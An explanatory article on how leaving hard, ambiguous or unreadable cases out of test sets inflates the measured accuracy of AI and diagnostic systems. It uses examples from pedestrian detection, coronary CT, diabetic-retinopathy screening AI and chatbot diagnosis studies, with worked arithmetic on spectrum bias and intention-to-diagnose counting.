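# How Leaving Hard and Ambiguous Cases out of Tests Inflates Measured AI Reliability

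## How dropping cases raises a test score

A test set is a collection of cases with known answers, and developers measure an AI system by counting how many it gets right. Test builders rarely keep every case they collect. They remove scans too blurred to read, comments their annotators disagree on, and questions whose answer key turns out to be wrong. The score then covers only the cases that remain. If the system does worse on the removed cases, and cases like them still turn up in use, its error rate will be higher in use than on the test.

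Pedestrian detection offers a plain example. CityPersons is a collection of street photographs on which researchers test software that finds people on foot, a component of self-driving cars. The usual score covers only a "reasonable" subset: pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall in the picture, with at least 65% of the body visible. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Imagine the Unseen*, counted 1,579 such people in the 500 validation images, and another 733 whose bodies were between 20% and 65% visible. Their best detector had a miss rate of 7.61% on the reasonable subset and 31.78% on the heavily hidden people. On the two groups together the figure was 19.54%. (The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over several settings of how many false alarms it may raise.)

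Zhang and colleagues published all three numbers, so a reader of their paper can see the difference. That difference is hidden when only the smallest number, the one for the reasonable subset, is reported. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that researchers most often use that subset to compare detectors. In their table of earlier detectors, the nine with results for both the reasonable and the heavily hidden subsets had miss rates of 8.7 to 11.0% on the first and 32.6 to 53.3% on the second. Feifel and colleagues argue that size and visible fraction are poor guides to which cases matter, and they point out that the rule can discard a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They would still give some cases more weight than others, since a missed person in the car's path matters more to them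 than one in a distant crowd.

Even the wider CityPersons figure excludes anyone less than 20% visible. On the separate test images, Zhang and colleagues also used a subset that includes pedestrians as short as 20 pixels. The same detector's miss rate was 34.86% on that subset, compared with 7.37% on the reasonable subset.

### Four kinds of dropped item

A *faulty item* has a wrong answer key, missing information or a broken scoring rule. If the key to an arithmetic question contains a typing error, for example, a system that answers correctly loses the mark. Removing or repairing that item makes the score more accurate. Removing a question that lacks a necessary figure is harder to justify. Such a question is a bad exam item, but real users often send incomplete questions, and how a system handles them is part of its reliability.

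An *unreadable item* has a definite answer that nobody can recover from the input. For example, a patient either has a clot in the leg or does not, but the ultrasound image may be too poor to tell. A test builder can delete the image, but someone at the clinic still has to decide what to do next for the patient.

An *ambiguous item* is one that careful, competent people answer differently given the same information. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) describes picture questions about battlefield first aid whose answer labels were rated correct, unclear or wrong by physicians and medical students. The physicians' doubts arose mainly over partly visible scenes, look-alike devices, unreadable details and treatment steps that closely follow one another. Five AI models averaged 79% on questions whose labels both physicians accepted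 and 65% on those whose labels both questioned. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 88 items, and the 95% interval for the 14-point gap runs from 0 to 28 points. The gap is also hard to interpret, because a model may have lost marks for disagreeing with a label that both physicians questioned.

The half-hidden pedestrian is a different kind of item, one that is *hard but has a definite answer*. Someone is standing behind the parked car, an annotator marked her position, and a detector that misses her has made a mistake. By contrast, a smudge that one annotator takes for a distant walker and another for a signpost is ambiguous. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), which uses a pedestrian dataset called EuroCity Persons, treats some ambiguity of that sort as inevitable in labelling. Unlike ambiguity, difficulty alone gives no reason to doubt the answer, so it is the weakest ground for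 removing an item from a reliability test.

One exclusion flag often covers several kinds of case. The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge was a competition that asked systems to find everyday objects, such as bicycles and sofas, in photographs. Everingham and Winn (2007), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, told entrants that the scoring would ignore objects marked "difficult", such as a clearly visible object that nobody could identify without relying heavily on its surroundings. In the pixel-labelling part of the contest, a single "void" mark covered ambiguous objects, difficult objects, heavily hidden objects and crowds too small to outline. Because the mark doesn't separate these categories, nobody can use it to restore only the objects that were hard to identify but had a definite answer.

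### Where items vanish

Items can leave a test at three points, and the point matters for what anyone can reconstruct afterwards.

Cases can first be dropped during sampling, when someone decides which cases to collect. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg veins. One study enrolled eligible patients consecutively and found that emergency clinicians' scans caught 70% of the clots and cleared 89% of the people without one. Studies that did not enrol consecutively reported 100% and 92 to 100%, respectively. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that the higher figures could come from leaving out complex cases, patients who were difficult to scan, or ambiguous results. They can only suggest this, because studies seldom record patients who never entered them, and a reader may not even know how many there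 were.

Cases can also be dropped at the labelling stage. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) trained a small language model to check whether a radiologist's written report agrees with an image classifier's scores for the X-ray. The reference answers came from fixed score thresholds and an automatic labeller applied to the reports. For the main test, they kept only reports on which a second automatic labeller agreed with the first, and the model judged 98.5% of the report-score pairs correctly. On a second test without that filter, it judged 93.4% correctly, an error rate more than four times as high (6.6% against 1.5%).

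The difference can't all be attributed to the filter. Cheng and colleagues built the two tests separately, and the unfiltered one contains more reports with uncertain wording. No clinician checked the labels, so where two labellers disagree, some of the model's apparent errors may come from faulty items whose reference answers are wrong.

The last point at which a case can be dropped is scoring, when a rule removes the system's result or converts it into something else. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) concerns software that matches patients to clinical trials. A clinician reviewed reference verdicts from a panel of language models and could call a patient-trial pair ambiguous. Counting each ambiguous pair as half an agreement gave 81.3% agreement, and counting each as a full agreement gave 96.9%. The 15.6-point difference is half the ambiguous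 share, so about 31% of the pairs were ambiguous. Dropping those pairs would have given roughly 95.5%, nearly the same as counting them as full agreements. Counting them as disagreements would have given about 66%, but the researchers reject that method because the clinician had written that the panel's reading was defensible in every ambiguous pair. The same verdicts can therefore produce scores about 30 points apart, depending on how the ambiguous pairs are counted.

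Exclusions at the scoring stage are the easiest to undo, since anyone with the raw results can rescore them under another rule. Everingham and Winn wrote that the final evaluation of the 2007 object challenge might include separate results with the difficult objects put back.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a system's answer matches the *reference standard*, the answer it is scored against, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. When no biopsy or similar check exists, test builders often ask several annotators and treat the *majority label*, the answer most of them gave, as correct. The share of annotators who gave that answer is the *agreement level*. An item on which five annotators split three to two can have the same majority label as one on which all five agree, and both items count equally toward accuracy.

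Medical tests are usually given two scores, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different consequences. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it clears. A test that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Many systems output a score, such as 0.83 for "probably cancer", and let the user choose the cut-off. Researchers often evaluate these systems by the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the system scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

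*F1* is commonly used where positives are rare, as with offensive posts. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positives that the system flags, also called sensitivity). A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

### The arithmetic

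Write *h* for the share of cases that the test builders dropped. Accuracy on all the cases is then a weighted average:

full accuracy = (1 − *h*) × kept accuracy + *h* × dropped accuracy

The *overestimate* is the score on the kept cases minus the score on all the cases the system would meet in use. Subtracting the line above from the kept accuracy leaves:

overestimate = *h* × (kept accuracy − dropped accuracy)

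Suppose the builders drop 10% of cases, and the system is right on 95% of the kept ones and 65% of the dropped ones. The published score is 95%, but accuracy on all cases is 92%. The overestimate is the share of cases dropped times the accuracy gap between kept and dropped cases, or 0.10 × 30 points = 3 points. Out of a thousand cases, the system makes 45 errors on the 900 kept ones and 35 on the 100 dropped ones. The total of 80 is 60% more than the 50 errors a user would expect from the published score.

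The share *h* has to be the share in use, which may differ from the share in the builders' original pool. If 10% of the collected scans were unreadable but 20% of a busy clinic's scans are, the same 30-point gap puts the test score 6 points above the accuracy in that clinic.

The formula requires the accuracy on the dropped cases, but often nobody has measured it. Without it, one can only calculate the lowest and highest possible full accuracy. In the example, the full accuracy is 0.90 × 95%, or 85.5%, if the system gets every dropped case wrong, and 95.5% if it gets every one right. The true value lies in this range, whose width always equals *h*.

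A published score of 95% can be at most 9.5 points too high and at most half a point too low, because a system that already does well on the kept cases has little room to do better on the dropped ones. Some analysts narrow this range by assuming that the dropped cases are missing at random, but researchers dispute that assumption for unreadable heart scans and eye photographs. Scoring a random sample of the dropped cases, even a modest one, is a sounder way to get an estimate.

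### Scores that need a different sum

The same formula applies to sensitivity and specificity, but it has to be calculated separately for diseased and healthy cases, each with its own *h*. Suppose the builders of a test start with 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and drop 20 of the ill patients and 45 of the healthy ones. If sensitivity is 95% on the kept cases and 50% on the dropped ones, it is overestimated by 0.20 × 45, or 9 points. If specificity is 20 points lower on the dropped cases, it is overestimated by 0.05 × 20, or 1 point. A reader told only that the study excluded 6.5% of patients could not tell that the real sensitivity is 86%.

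Averaging F1 scores by share of items does not generally give the F1 for the whole test. Suppose that on 900 kept items a system finds 90 positives, misses 10 and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. On 100 dropped items it finds 5, misses 5 and raises 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.33. Weighting the two scores by 90% and 10% gives 0.84, but the F1 on all 1,000 items is 0.83. The two figures differ because F1 ignores correctly cleared negatives, and the dropped items contain more than 10% of the hits, misses and false alarms combined. Adding up these counts across all items before computing F1 avoids the error.

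AUC for the full test is harder still to work out, because AUC compares positive cases with negative ones in pairs. If builders drop 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, 81% of all positive-negative pairs contain only kept cases, 1% contain only dropped cases, and 18% contain one of each. The separate AUCs for the kept and dropped cases leave out these mixed pairs, so someone has to run the system on every case to find the full AUC.

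*Occlusion for Free* (2026) includes such a rerun for a score used to recognise partly hidden pedestrians. Among pedestrians that a detector had already found, the score separated heavily hidden people from fully visible ones with an AUC of 0.909. But the detector misses 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians and only 3% of the visible ones, so many of the hardest cases were never scored. On all 709 annotated test pedestrians, with the annotators' boxes in place of the detector's, the AUC was 0.888. The drop is small, and the 95% interval around the lower figure (0.852 to 0.921) includes the higher one. The detector, which runs before the score is computed, had filtered out the missed pedestrians without anyone choosing to exclude them.

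The overall pedestrian miss rate on CityPersons is not a weighted average of the group rates either. Weighting 7.61% and 31.78% by the 1,579 and 733 people in each group gives 15.3%, well below the 19.54% that Zhang and colleagues measured. This is partly because the benchmark takes a geometric mean over nine false-alarm settings, and the geometric mean for a mixed group is generally higher than the weighted average of the separate groups' geometric means.

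### Spectrum bias

The idea comes from medicine. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many diagnostic tests were adopted with optimism and then proved worthless. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two recurring problems. In some, the people who read the test and the people who established the true diagnosis had not worked independently. In others, the range of patients was too narrow. Including only clearly ill and clearly healthy people overstated how well the test could confirm disease and rule it out. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

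"Spectrum bias" now means an error in a test's measured accuracy caused by studying cases that differ in severity or difficulty from those met in use. Later writers coined the phrase from Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion of a patient "spectrum". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) point out in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the phrase themselves.

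Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simulation. Many diseases are a matter of degree. A person has diabetes, for example, if their blood glucose is above some threshold. Every measurement has some error, which changes the diagnosis mostly for people near the threshold. In one simulated population, where 20% had the disease and many people were near the threshold, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In another, where 20% also had the disease but fewer people were near the threshold, the same test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. Removing borderline cases from a test set turns the first kind of population into the second.

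A doctor who relies on accuracy figures from the wrong study will misread individual results. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection that had 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a case-control study, which recruits sick and healthy participants separately. In the general population, its sensitivity was 72% and its specificity was 92%. If one patient in ten has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the case-control figures, but 50% based on the general-population figures.

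Usher-Smith and colleagues nevertheless prefer the name "spectrum effect", because a test's performance inherently varies between groups of patients. Pavlou and colleagues add that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group. A 7.61% miss rate is indeed accurate for pedestrians who are mostly visible, but it is a mistake to apply it to everyone on a street. *Recognising Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests Part 1* (Hall, Kea and Wang, 2019) lists dropping indeterminate results as a frequent source of spectrum bias, alongside case-control designs and convenience sampling.

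### When dropping cases does not inflate the score

The formula gives an overestimate of zero whenever the system does equally well on the kept and dropped cases, however many cases the builders drop. Dropping cases at random produces no overestimate on average. Dropping cases judged hard can also produce none, if those cases happen to be no harder for the system than the rest.

Cheng and colleagues provide an example, although they split their test for another purpose. They suspected that a crude program could pass many items by noticing that a report affirmed no finding while some classifier score was high. They called the 268 items open to this trick easy and the other 256 hard, regardless of clinical difficulty. The crude program scored 94.0% on the easy items, 56.3% on the hard ones and 75.6% overall. The trained model scored 98.8% on the easy items and 98.3% on the hard ones. Dropping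 the hard items would have raised the crude program's score by 18.4 points and the trained model's by about a quarter of a point, reducing the gap between them from 23 points to 5.

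## Unreadable images: heart scans and eye-screening AI

Coronary CT angiography is an X-ray scan of the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors use it to check whether an artery has narrowed, but some scans are too poor to judge. In studies of these scans, the readers were people rather than AI. The patients also had conventional angiography, in which a doctor passes a thin tube to the heart, injects dye and films the arteries. The researchers therefore knew which of the patients with unreadable scans were ill, information that many AI tests lack.

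Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, pooled 26 of these studies, with 2,298 patients. They found 120 eligible studies but could calculate accuracy both with and without the unreadable scans for only those 26.

### Four ways to count an unreadable scan

Accuracy studies usually sort patients into a 2×2 table: scan positive or negative, disease present or absent. An unreadable scan doesn't fit any of the four categories, so researchers either leave the patient out or count the scan as positive or negative. Schuetz and colleagues used a 3×2 table, which adds a row for unreadable scans, divided into patients with and without the disease. Readers can use that table to calculate accuracy under different rules for counting unreadable scans.

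Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalysed the 26 studies under four of them:

| Counting rule | Unreadable scan, diseased patient | Unreadable scan, healthy patient | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | not counted | not counted | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count as positive | hit | false alarm | 98.1% | 75.9% |
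| Count as negative | miss | correctly cleared | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Intention-to-diagnose | miss | false alarm | 91.7% | 76.2% |

(Ma and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each rule, so figures that ought to match, such as the two specificities near 76%, differ slightly.)

*Intention-to-diagnose analysis* counts every unreadable result as an error. Excluding unreadable scans instead raises measured sensitivity by 6.3 percentage points and specificity by 11.2 points. The share of diseased patients the scan misses is 2% when unreadable scans are excluded and about 8% when they count as errors.

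Two of the other rules match what a clinic might do. A cautious clinic treats unreadable scans as positive and sends all those patients for conventional angiography. It misses few diseased patients, but about a quarter of the healthy ones undergo an invasive procedure they did not need. Another clinic might treat unreadable scans as negative and send those patients home. No clinic could follow the intention-to-diagnose rule, because choosing which mistake to record requires knowing the patient's true condition. The rule penalizes failure to give an answer and produces the lowest score the data allow.

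Schuetz and colleagues recommend the intention-to-diagnose approach, which counts unreadable scans as errors, because it gives a more realistic picture of what a test can do in a clinic. They found that the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often diseased patients get a positive result than healthy ones do, was 9.1 when they excluded unreadable scans and 4.4 when they counted them as errors. Pavlou and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 under intention-to-diagnose and between 0.96 and 0.99 under the alternatives.

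### The missing-at-random objection

Ma and colleagues think intention-to-diagnose is too harsh. They treat an unreadable scan as a missing result and ask what it would have been. Suppose that, among diseased patients, the unreadable scans would have come out positive just as often as the readable ones did, and that the same holds among healthy patients. Statisticians call such results *missing at random*. The readable scans are then a fair sample of each group:

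P(positive | diseased, readable) = P(positive | diseased)

Dropping the unreadable scans then leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased. An accidentally contaminated urine sample is a clear example. The assumption can hold even when unreadable results are more common in one group than the other. For instance, one type of bile duct X-ray can fail more often in healthy patients than in diseased ones.

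Ma and colleagues simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. When 10% of results were missing at random, excluding them recovered both figures almost exactly, while the intention-to-diagnose approach understated each by about 12% of its true value. But they assumed in every simulation that results were missing at random, so the study can't show whether that is true of real scans. They acknowledge that if it isn't, the size and direction of the error are hard to predict.

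Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Ma and colleagues want to know how well a scan detects disease when it works, but a doctor who orders one also needs to know how often it will work. If a scan with 98% sensitivity fails at random one time in ten, it identifies only 88% of diseased patients. Ma and colleagues point out, though, that ignoring failed results is appropriate when staff can repeat the test and do so.

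Whether unreadable heart scans are missing at random depends partly on why they fail. Haase, Schlattmann and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, gathered individual records for 5,332 people with chest pain, of whom 554 (10.4%) had unreadable scans. Heart rate was the only factor significantly linked to an unreadable scan. That gives the objection some support, since a fast pulse during the scan is not the disease being tested for. Pavlou and colleagues, however, name calcium deposits in the vessels as a common reason for failure. Calcium builds up in diseased arteries, so if it is often the cause, the assumption that scans are missing at random looks much less safe.

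Motion blur also varies in degree, so a pulse fast enough to ruin one scan may leave another readable but misleading. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, phase II dose-finding study* offers a rough check because it tested landiolol, a drug that slows the heart. On placebo, 34 of 58 patients had readable scans, and doctors classified 29 of those 34 correctly (85%). On the higher dose, 41 of 53 had readable scans, and doctors classified 39 correctly (95%). If blur only made scans unreadable, slowing the heart should not have improved accuracy on the readable ones. The improvement hints that blur also makes some readable scans misleading, but the comparison rests on only seven errors.

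### What exclusion hides about heart scans

Haase and colleagues included unreadable scans in their main analysis, an approach called intention-to-diagnose. The AUC was 0.897, compared with 0.949 when they left those scans out. By their counts, the scan was correct for 80.3% of all patients and 89.6% of patients with a readable scan.

The choice matters even more when comparing machines. Older scanners, with up to 64 detector rows, produced unreadable scans in 11.5% of patients, compared with 2.9% for newer scanners with more rows. Among readable scans, the two were almost equally accurate, at 89.6% for the older scanners and 91.1% for the newer ones. Among all patients, accuracy was 79.3% and 88.5%. Most of the newer scanners' advantage came from failing less often, which would have been hidden if the failures had been excluded.

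When Haase and colleagues included everyone, the scan performed worse in women than in men (an AUC of 0.874 against 0.907). The difference was no longer significant when they excluded the unreadable scans. Women had higher heart rates during scanning, which may explain this.

Excluding the unreadable scans would also have changed the advice to doctors, by making the scan look suitable for a wider range of patients. Haase and colleagues recommend the scan for patients whose chance of disease beforehand is between 7% and 67%. Within that range, the chance of disease is above 50% after a positive scan and 15% or lower after a negative one. At the bottom of the range, the chance after a positive scan is 50.9% if unreadable scans are counted as errors and 68.0% if they are excluded. At the top, the chance after a negative scan is 15.0% if they are counted as errors and 8.6% if they are excluded.

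The intention-to-diagnose figures need some care because they count an unreadable scan of a healthy person as a positive result, although no doctor would tell that person the scan was positive. For a patient with a clear positive scan, 68.0% is the better estimate. The 50.9% applies to the decision to order the scan, before anyone knows whether it will be readable.

Counting failures as errors doesn't always overturn the result of a comparison. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* also used the conservative rule, and older scanners again accounted for most of the unreadable results. CT still outperformed both the exercise electrocardiogram and SPECT, a nuclear heart scan.

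### Eye photographs that a screening system rejects

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina and refer patients to an eye doctor if the damage has passed a set stage ("referable" disease). Several companies sell AI that reads the photographs. Small pupils and cataracts, which cloud the lens, can make a photograph ungradable, meaning nobody can judge it.

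Published accuracy for this kind of AI is high. Uy, Fielding and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, pooled prospective studies in real clinics. Across ten datasets with 45,785 patients, sensitivity was 95.3% and specificity 92.0%. They deliberately excluded ungradable photographs, reasoning that including them could misrepresent the AI's performance. That is fair for measuring how well the software reads good photographs, but a health service deciding whether to buy it also has to plan for the ungradable ones.

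Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, measured how much difference this can make. They photographed the eyes of 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre without drops to widen the pupils. An ophthalmologist then examined every patient with the pupils widened, which established the true condition even where the photograph was useless. One of the systems they tested was IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous system of this kind approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

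IDx-DR gave a result for 1,145 of 1,716 patients, or two-thirds. It rejected the photographs of 438 patients as too poor, and staff could not take the full set of photographs it needs for the other 133. Among patients with a result, sensitivity was 90.2% and specificity was 83.0%. Counting each missing result as an error lowers these figures to 52.7% and 56.9%. Excluding patients without a result therefore overstates sensitivity by 37.5 points, because 130 of the 313 patients with referable disease got no result.

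If staff told the 571 people without a usable photograph that nothing was wrong, the programme would miss nearly half of the diseased patients, which is the 52.7% sensitivity. A sensibly run programme would send those people to an eye doctor instead. It would then catch 295 of the 313 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 94%, but 571 of its 900 referrals would be made only because there was no usable photograph. The score on all patients therefore depends on what the clinic does with a missing result, and an accuracy study can report it only if somebody has specified that.

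The counting rule can also determine which product looks better. Poschkamp and colleagues ran a second system, RetCAD, on the same photographs. RetCAD gives every image a severity score, even those it marks as poor quality, so only the 98 patients with no photograph lacked a result.

- On patients with a result, IDx-DR had the higher sensitivity, 90.2% against 70.4%.
- On all patients, with no result counted as an error, RetCAD had the higher sensitivity, 60.1% against 52.7%.
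- If the clinic refers everyone without a result, IDx-DR misses 18 patients with referable disease and RetCAD misses 80, but IDx-DR sends 900 people to the eye doctor and RetCAD only 369.

Poschkamp and colleagues then lowered RetCAD's referral threshold. At the new threshold, RetCAD missed two patients with severe disease, the same number as IDx-DR, but made 766 referrals compared with IDx-DR's 900. They chose the new threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so another clinic should expect somewhat worse results.

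An ophthalmologist who looked only at the photographs could judge 1,217 patients, barely more than IDx-DR, so the software was not the main reason for the missing results. The ophthalmologist's sensitivity was 78.2% on the readable photographs and 48.2% on all patients.

IDx-DR's approval was based on a trial with far fewer failures. According to Poschkamp and colleagues, 892 patients completed that trial, 73 of them could not be fully analysed, and sensitivity was 87.2%. If disease was as common among the 73 as among the rest, counting them as errors would lower sensitivity to about 80%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the trial's targets as 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. In the German clinic, IDx-DR met both targets among patients who got a result, but missed both when all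 patients were counted.

The share of failures depends heavily on how staff take the photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues cite a comparison of seven screening systems by Lee and colleagues, in which human graders found 2.5% of images ungradable where staff widened the pupils, and 16.2% where staff did so only after a photograph had failed. Duggal and colleagues report that the systems' sensitivities in that comparison ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. A clinic that buys a system because it did well in a trial with widened pupils, and then skips the eye drops to save time, can end up with several times as many missing results as the trial did.

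### Systems that grade the ungradable

Unlike IDx-DR, which returns no result for a photograph it can't use, other systems grade nearly every image. In the Indian study by Duggal and colleagues, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, while the AI labelled only four ungradable. Of the graders' 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the AI labelled none of these ungradable.

Studies that drop ungradable photographs rely on expert graders to identify them. A clinic that uses AI because it has no expert graders can't apply the same filter, so a patient with a clouded eye receives whatever result the software gives. The study's score on gradable images measures how the software performs after experts have filtered the photographs, which is not how the clinic uses it.

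Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, tested a system on 587 people at mobile clinics in Dominica. A trained local grader provided the reference standard but could not grade either eye of 52 people. The researchers counted these people as needing referral, as the local programme would. By the paper's counts, the AI's sensitivity was 77.5% with them and 81.4% without them, though the paper also prints 80.4%. Specificity was 91.5% both ways because all 52 counted as needing referral, so they affected only sensitivity.

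The small drop in sensitivity is partly a result of that choice. Nobody knew whether the 52 people had retinopathy. The AI recommended referral for 32 of them, and each recommendation counted as a true positive whether or not the software had detected any disease. Kemp and colleagues consider the figure that excludes the 52 a more reliable guide to the algorithm. The software normally asks the operator to retake a poor photograph, but the researchers had switched that feature off so that the AI could not influence the grader.

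Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, decided before seeing any results to count photographs the AI called ungradable as positive, because under Australian guidelines such patients should be referred. However, they excluded 33 of the 236 participants, whose photographs were missing or unreadable to the human graders, because they had no reference standard. Small pupils were the reason in 21 cases and cataracts in seven. Among the remaining 203 participants, sensitivity was 96.9% and specificity was 87.7%.

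They also calculated how far the 33 could have changed the result. Sensitivity would be 85.9% if all of them had referable disease, and specificity would be 76.1% if none did. The pooled review by Uy and colleagues includes this study with its 203 gradable patients.

For *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues had staff at ten Danish general practices photograph patients' eyes. The AI marked no images as poor, while two human checkers rejected 18.6%. Sensitivity was 73.7% on all 336 images analysed and 80.0% without the poor ones, while specificity fell from 90.2% to 89.0%. Only 19 images came from diseased eyes, so the 95% interval for the 73.7% sensitivity runs from 51% to 88%. Krogh and colleagues had also dropped images on which two eye specialists disagreed about whether retinopathy was present, so even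 their "all images" analysis leaves out ambiguous cases.

### Testing the assumption on eye photographs

These studies allow a better test of the missing-at-random assumption than the heart scans do, because the software graded photographs that people could not read. The Danish study is the most direct test, since every patient later had a full eye examination. On the 62 poor images, the AI found two of the four diseased eyes and cleared 56 of the 58 healthy ones. On the good images, it found 12 of 15 and cleared 230 of 259. It therefore flagged a smaller share of both diseased and healthy eyes when the image was poor. The software counts red spots on the retina, and a blurred photograph presumably shows fewer of them. Four diseased eyes are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is what one would expect if the assumption were false.

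The systems in Australia and Dominica, by contrast, recommended referral for most people with ungradable photographs. In Australia, the AI produced a result for 29 of the 33 and referred 22 of them. If it was as accurate on these people as on everyone else, as the assumption requires, about three-quarters of them would need to have referable disease to produce that many referrals, compared with about one in six of the people with readable photographs. The same calculation for Dominica also gives about three-quarters, compared with two in five of those with readable photographs.

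Patients with ungradable photographs may not be much sicker than other patients. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. They were old (mean age 72), but their blood sugar was slightly lower than that of people with readable photographs. At the next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable photographs again. Among those whose photographs were now readable, about 14% had retinopathy, compared with 19.3% of people whose first photographs were readable. Even if everyone with ungradable photographs both times had retinopathy, 38% of the group would have had it.

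The Scottish patients had only recently been diagnosed with diabetes, and patients who have had it longer could well be sicker. In the German study, where patients had lived with diabetes for 17 years on average, referable disease was somewhat more common in those without an IDx-DR result (23%) than in those with one (16%). Both figures are well below three-quarters, so it is more likely that poor photographs themselves pushed the Australian and Dominican software towards referral.

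So the assumption probably fails for these systems, and the direction of the error depends on the software. If it classifies blurred photographs as diseased, it will send too many people to the eye doctor, though this also gets cataracts examined. Software that classifies them as healthy will reassure people whose retinas nobody has seen. When a test leaves out the ungradable photographs, buyers can't tell from the results which error a system makes.

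### Chatbots that give no diagnosis

A language model can also fail to give a usable answer when its input is legible. Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, asked GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, whether 300 growths on or near the ovary were benign or malignant. The model received an expert's short written description of each growth instead of the ultrasound images. Prompt A gave the growth's shape, size and blood flow, and prompt B added the level of a blood marker called CA125. Laboratory examination of the removed tissue supplied the true answer for every growth.

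The comparison included an expert's own judgement and two established aids. ADNEX is a statistical model that estimates the risk of cancer, and the Simple Rules are a checklist of ten ultrasound features that does not apply to every growth. Soccio and colleagues scored the methods with intention-to-diagnose and again with the inconclusive cases left out. Their counts give these accuracies:

| Method | Growths without a verdict | Accuracy, those excluded | Accuracy, those counted as errors |
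|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Simple Rules | 74 | 88.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5, prompt A | 27 | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5, prompt B | 13 | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| ADNEX | 0 | 74.7% | 74.7% |

The Simple Rules rank ahead of the expert when inconclusive cases are excluded, but last when those cases count as errors. The order of the two GPT-5 prompts also reverses. Prompt A looks better under exclusion because it left more growths undecided, and its sensitivity falls from 79.4% to 72.3% when those count as errors.

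Neither column is quite fair to the Simple Rules. The 88.5% comes from the 226 growths that the checklist could classify, while the expert's 87.3% covers all 300, including the 74 that the checklist could not handle. A fair comparison would score the expert on the same 226. But counting an unclassifiable growth as a wrong diagnosis undervalues the checklist, because a doctor who sees that it does not apply can still call an expert. The same is true of a chatbot that declines to answer, provided somebody else is there to decide. Soccio and colleagues asked GPT-5 each question only once, so they could not tell how many inconclusive replies a second attempt would have resolved.

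Chatbot studies can exclude cases for reasons other than a missing answer. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the model the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for serious interactions only. They compared its answers with those of UpToDate, a commercial interaction checker. UpToDate divides serious interactions into those that call for a change in treatment and combinations to avoid altogether. The model chose the same category as UpToDate for 55 of 84 patients, or 65.5%.

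The other 17 patients were missing from that figure because UpToDate had found no serious interaction in their lists. ChatGPT-5 had raised at least one serious alert for each of them. When Ceylan and colleagues counted these patients as disagreements, agreement fell to 54.5%.

The exclusion removed more than the 11-point difference suggests. These 17 were the only patients for whom, by UpToDate's standard, the model should have raised no serious alert, and it got none of them right. The published specificity of 52.4% does not reflect this, because it measures how well the model told the two serious categories apart. Individual alerts show the same tendency. Of the 726 that ChatGPT-5 raised, 646 concerned drug pairs that UpToDate rated as less serious or did not list as interacting.

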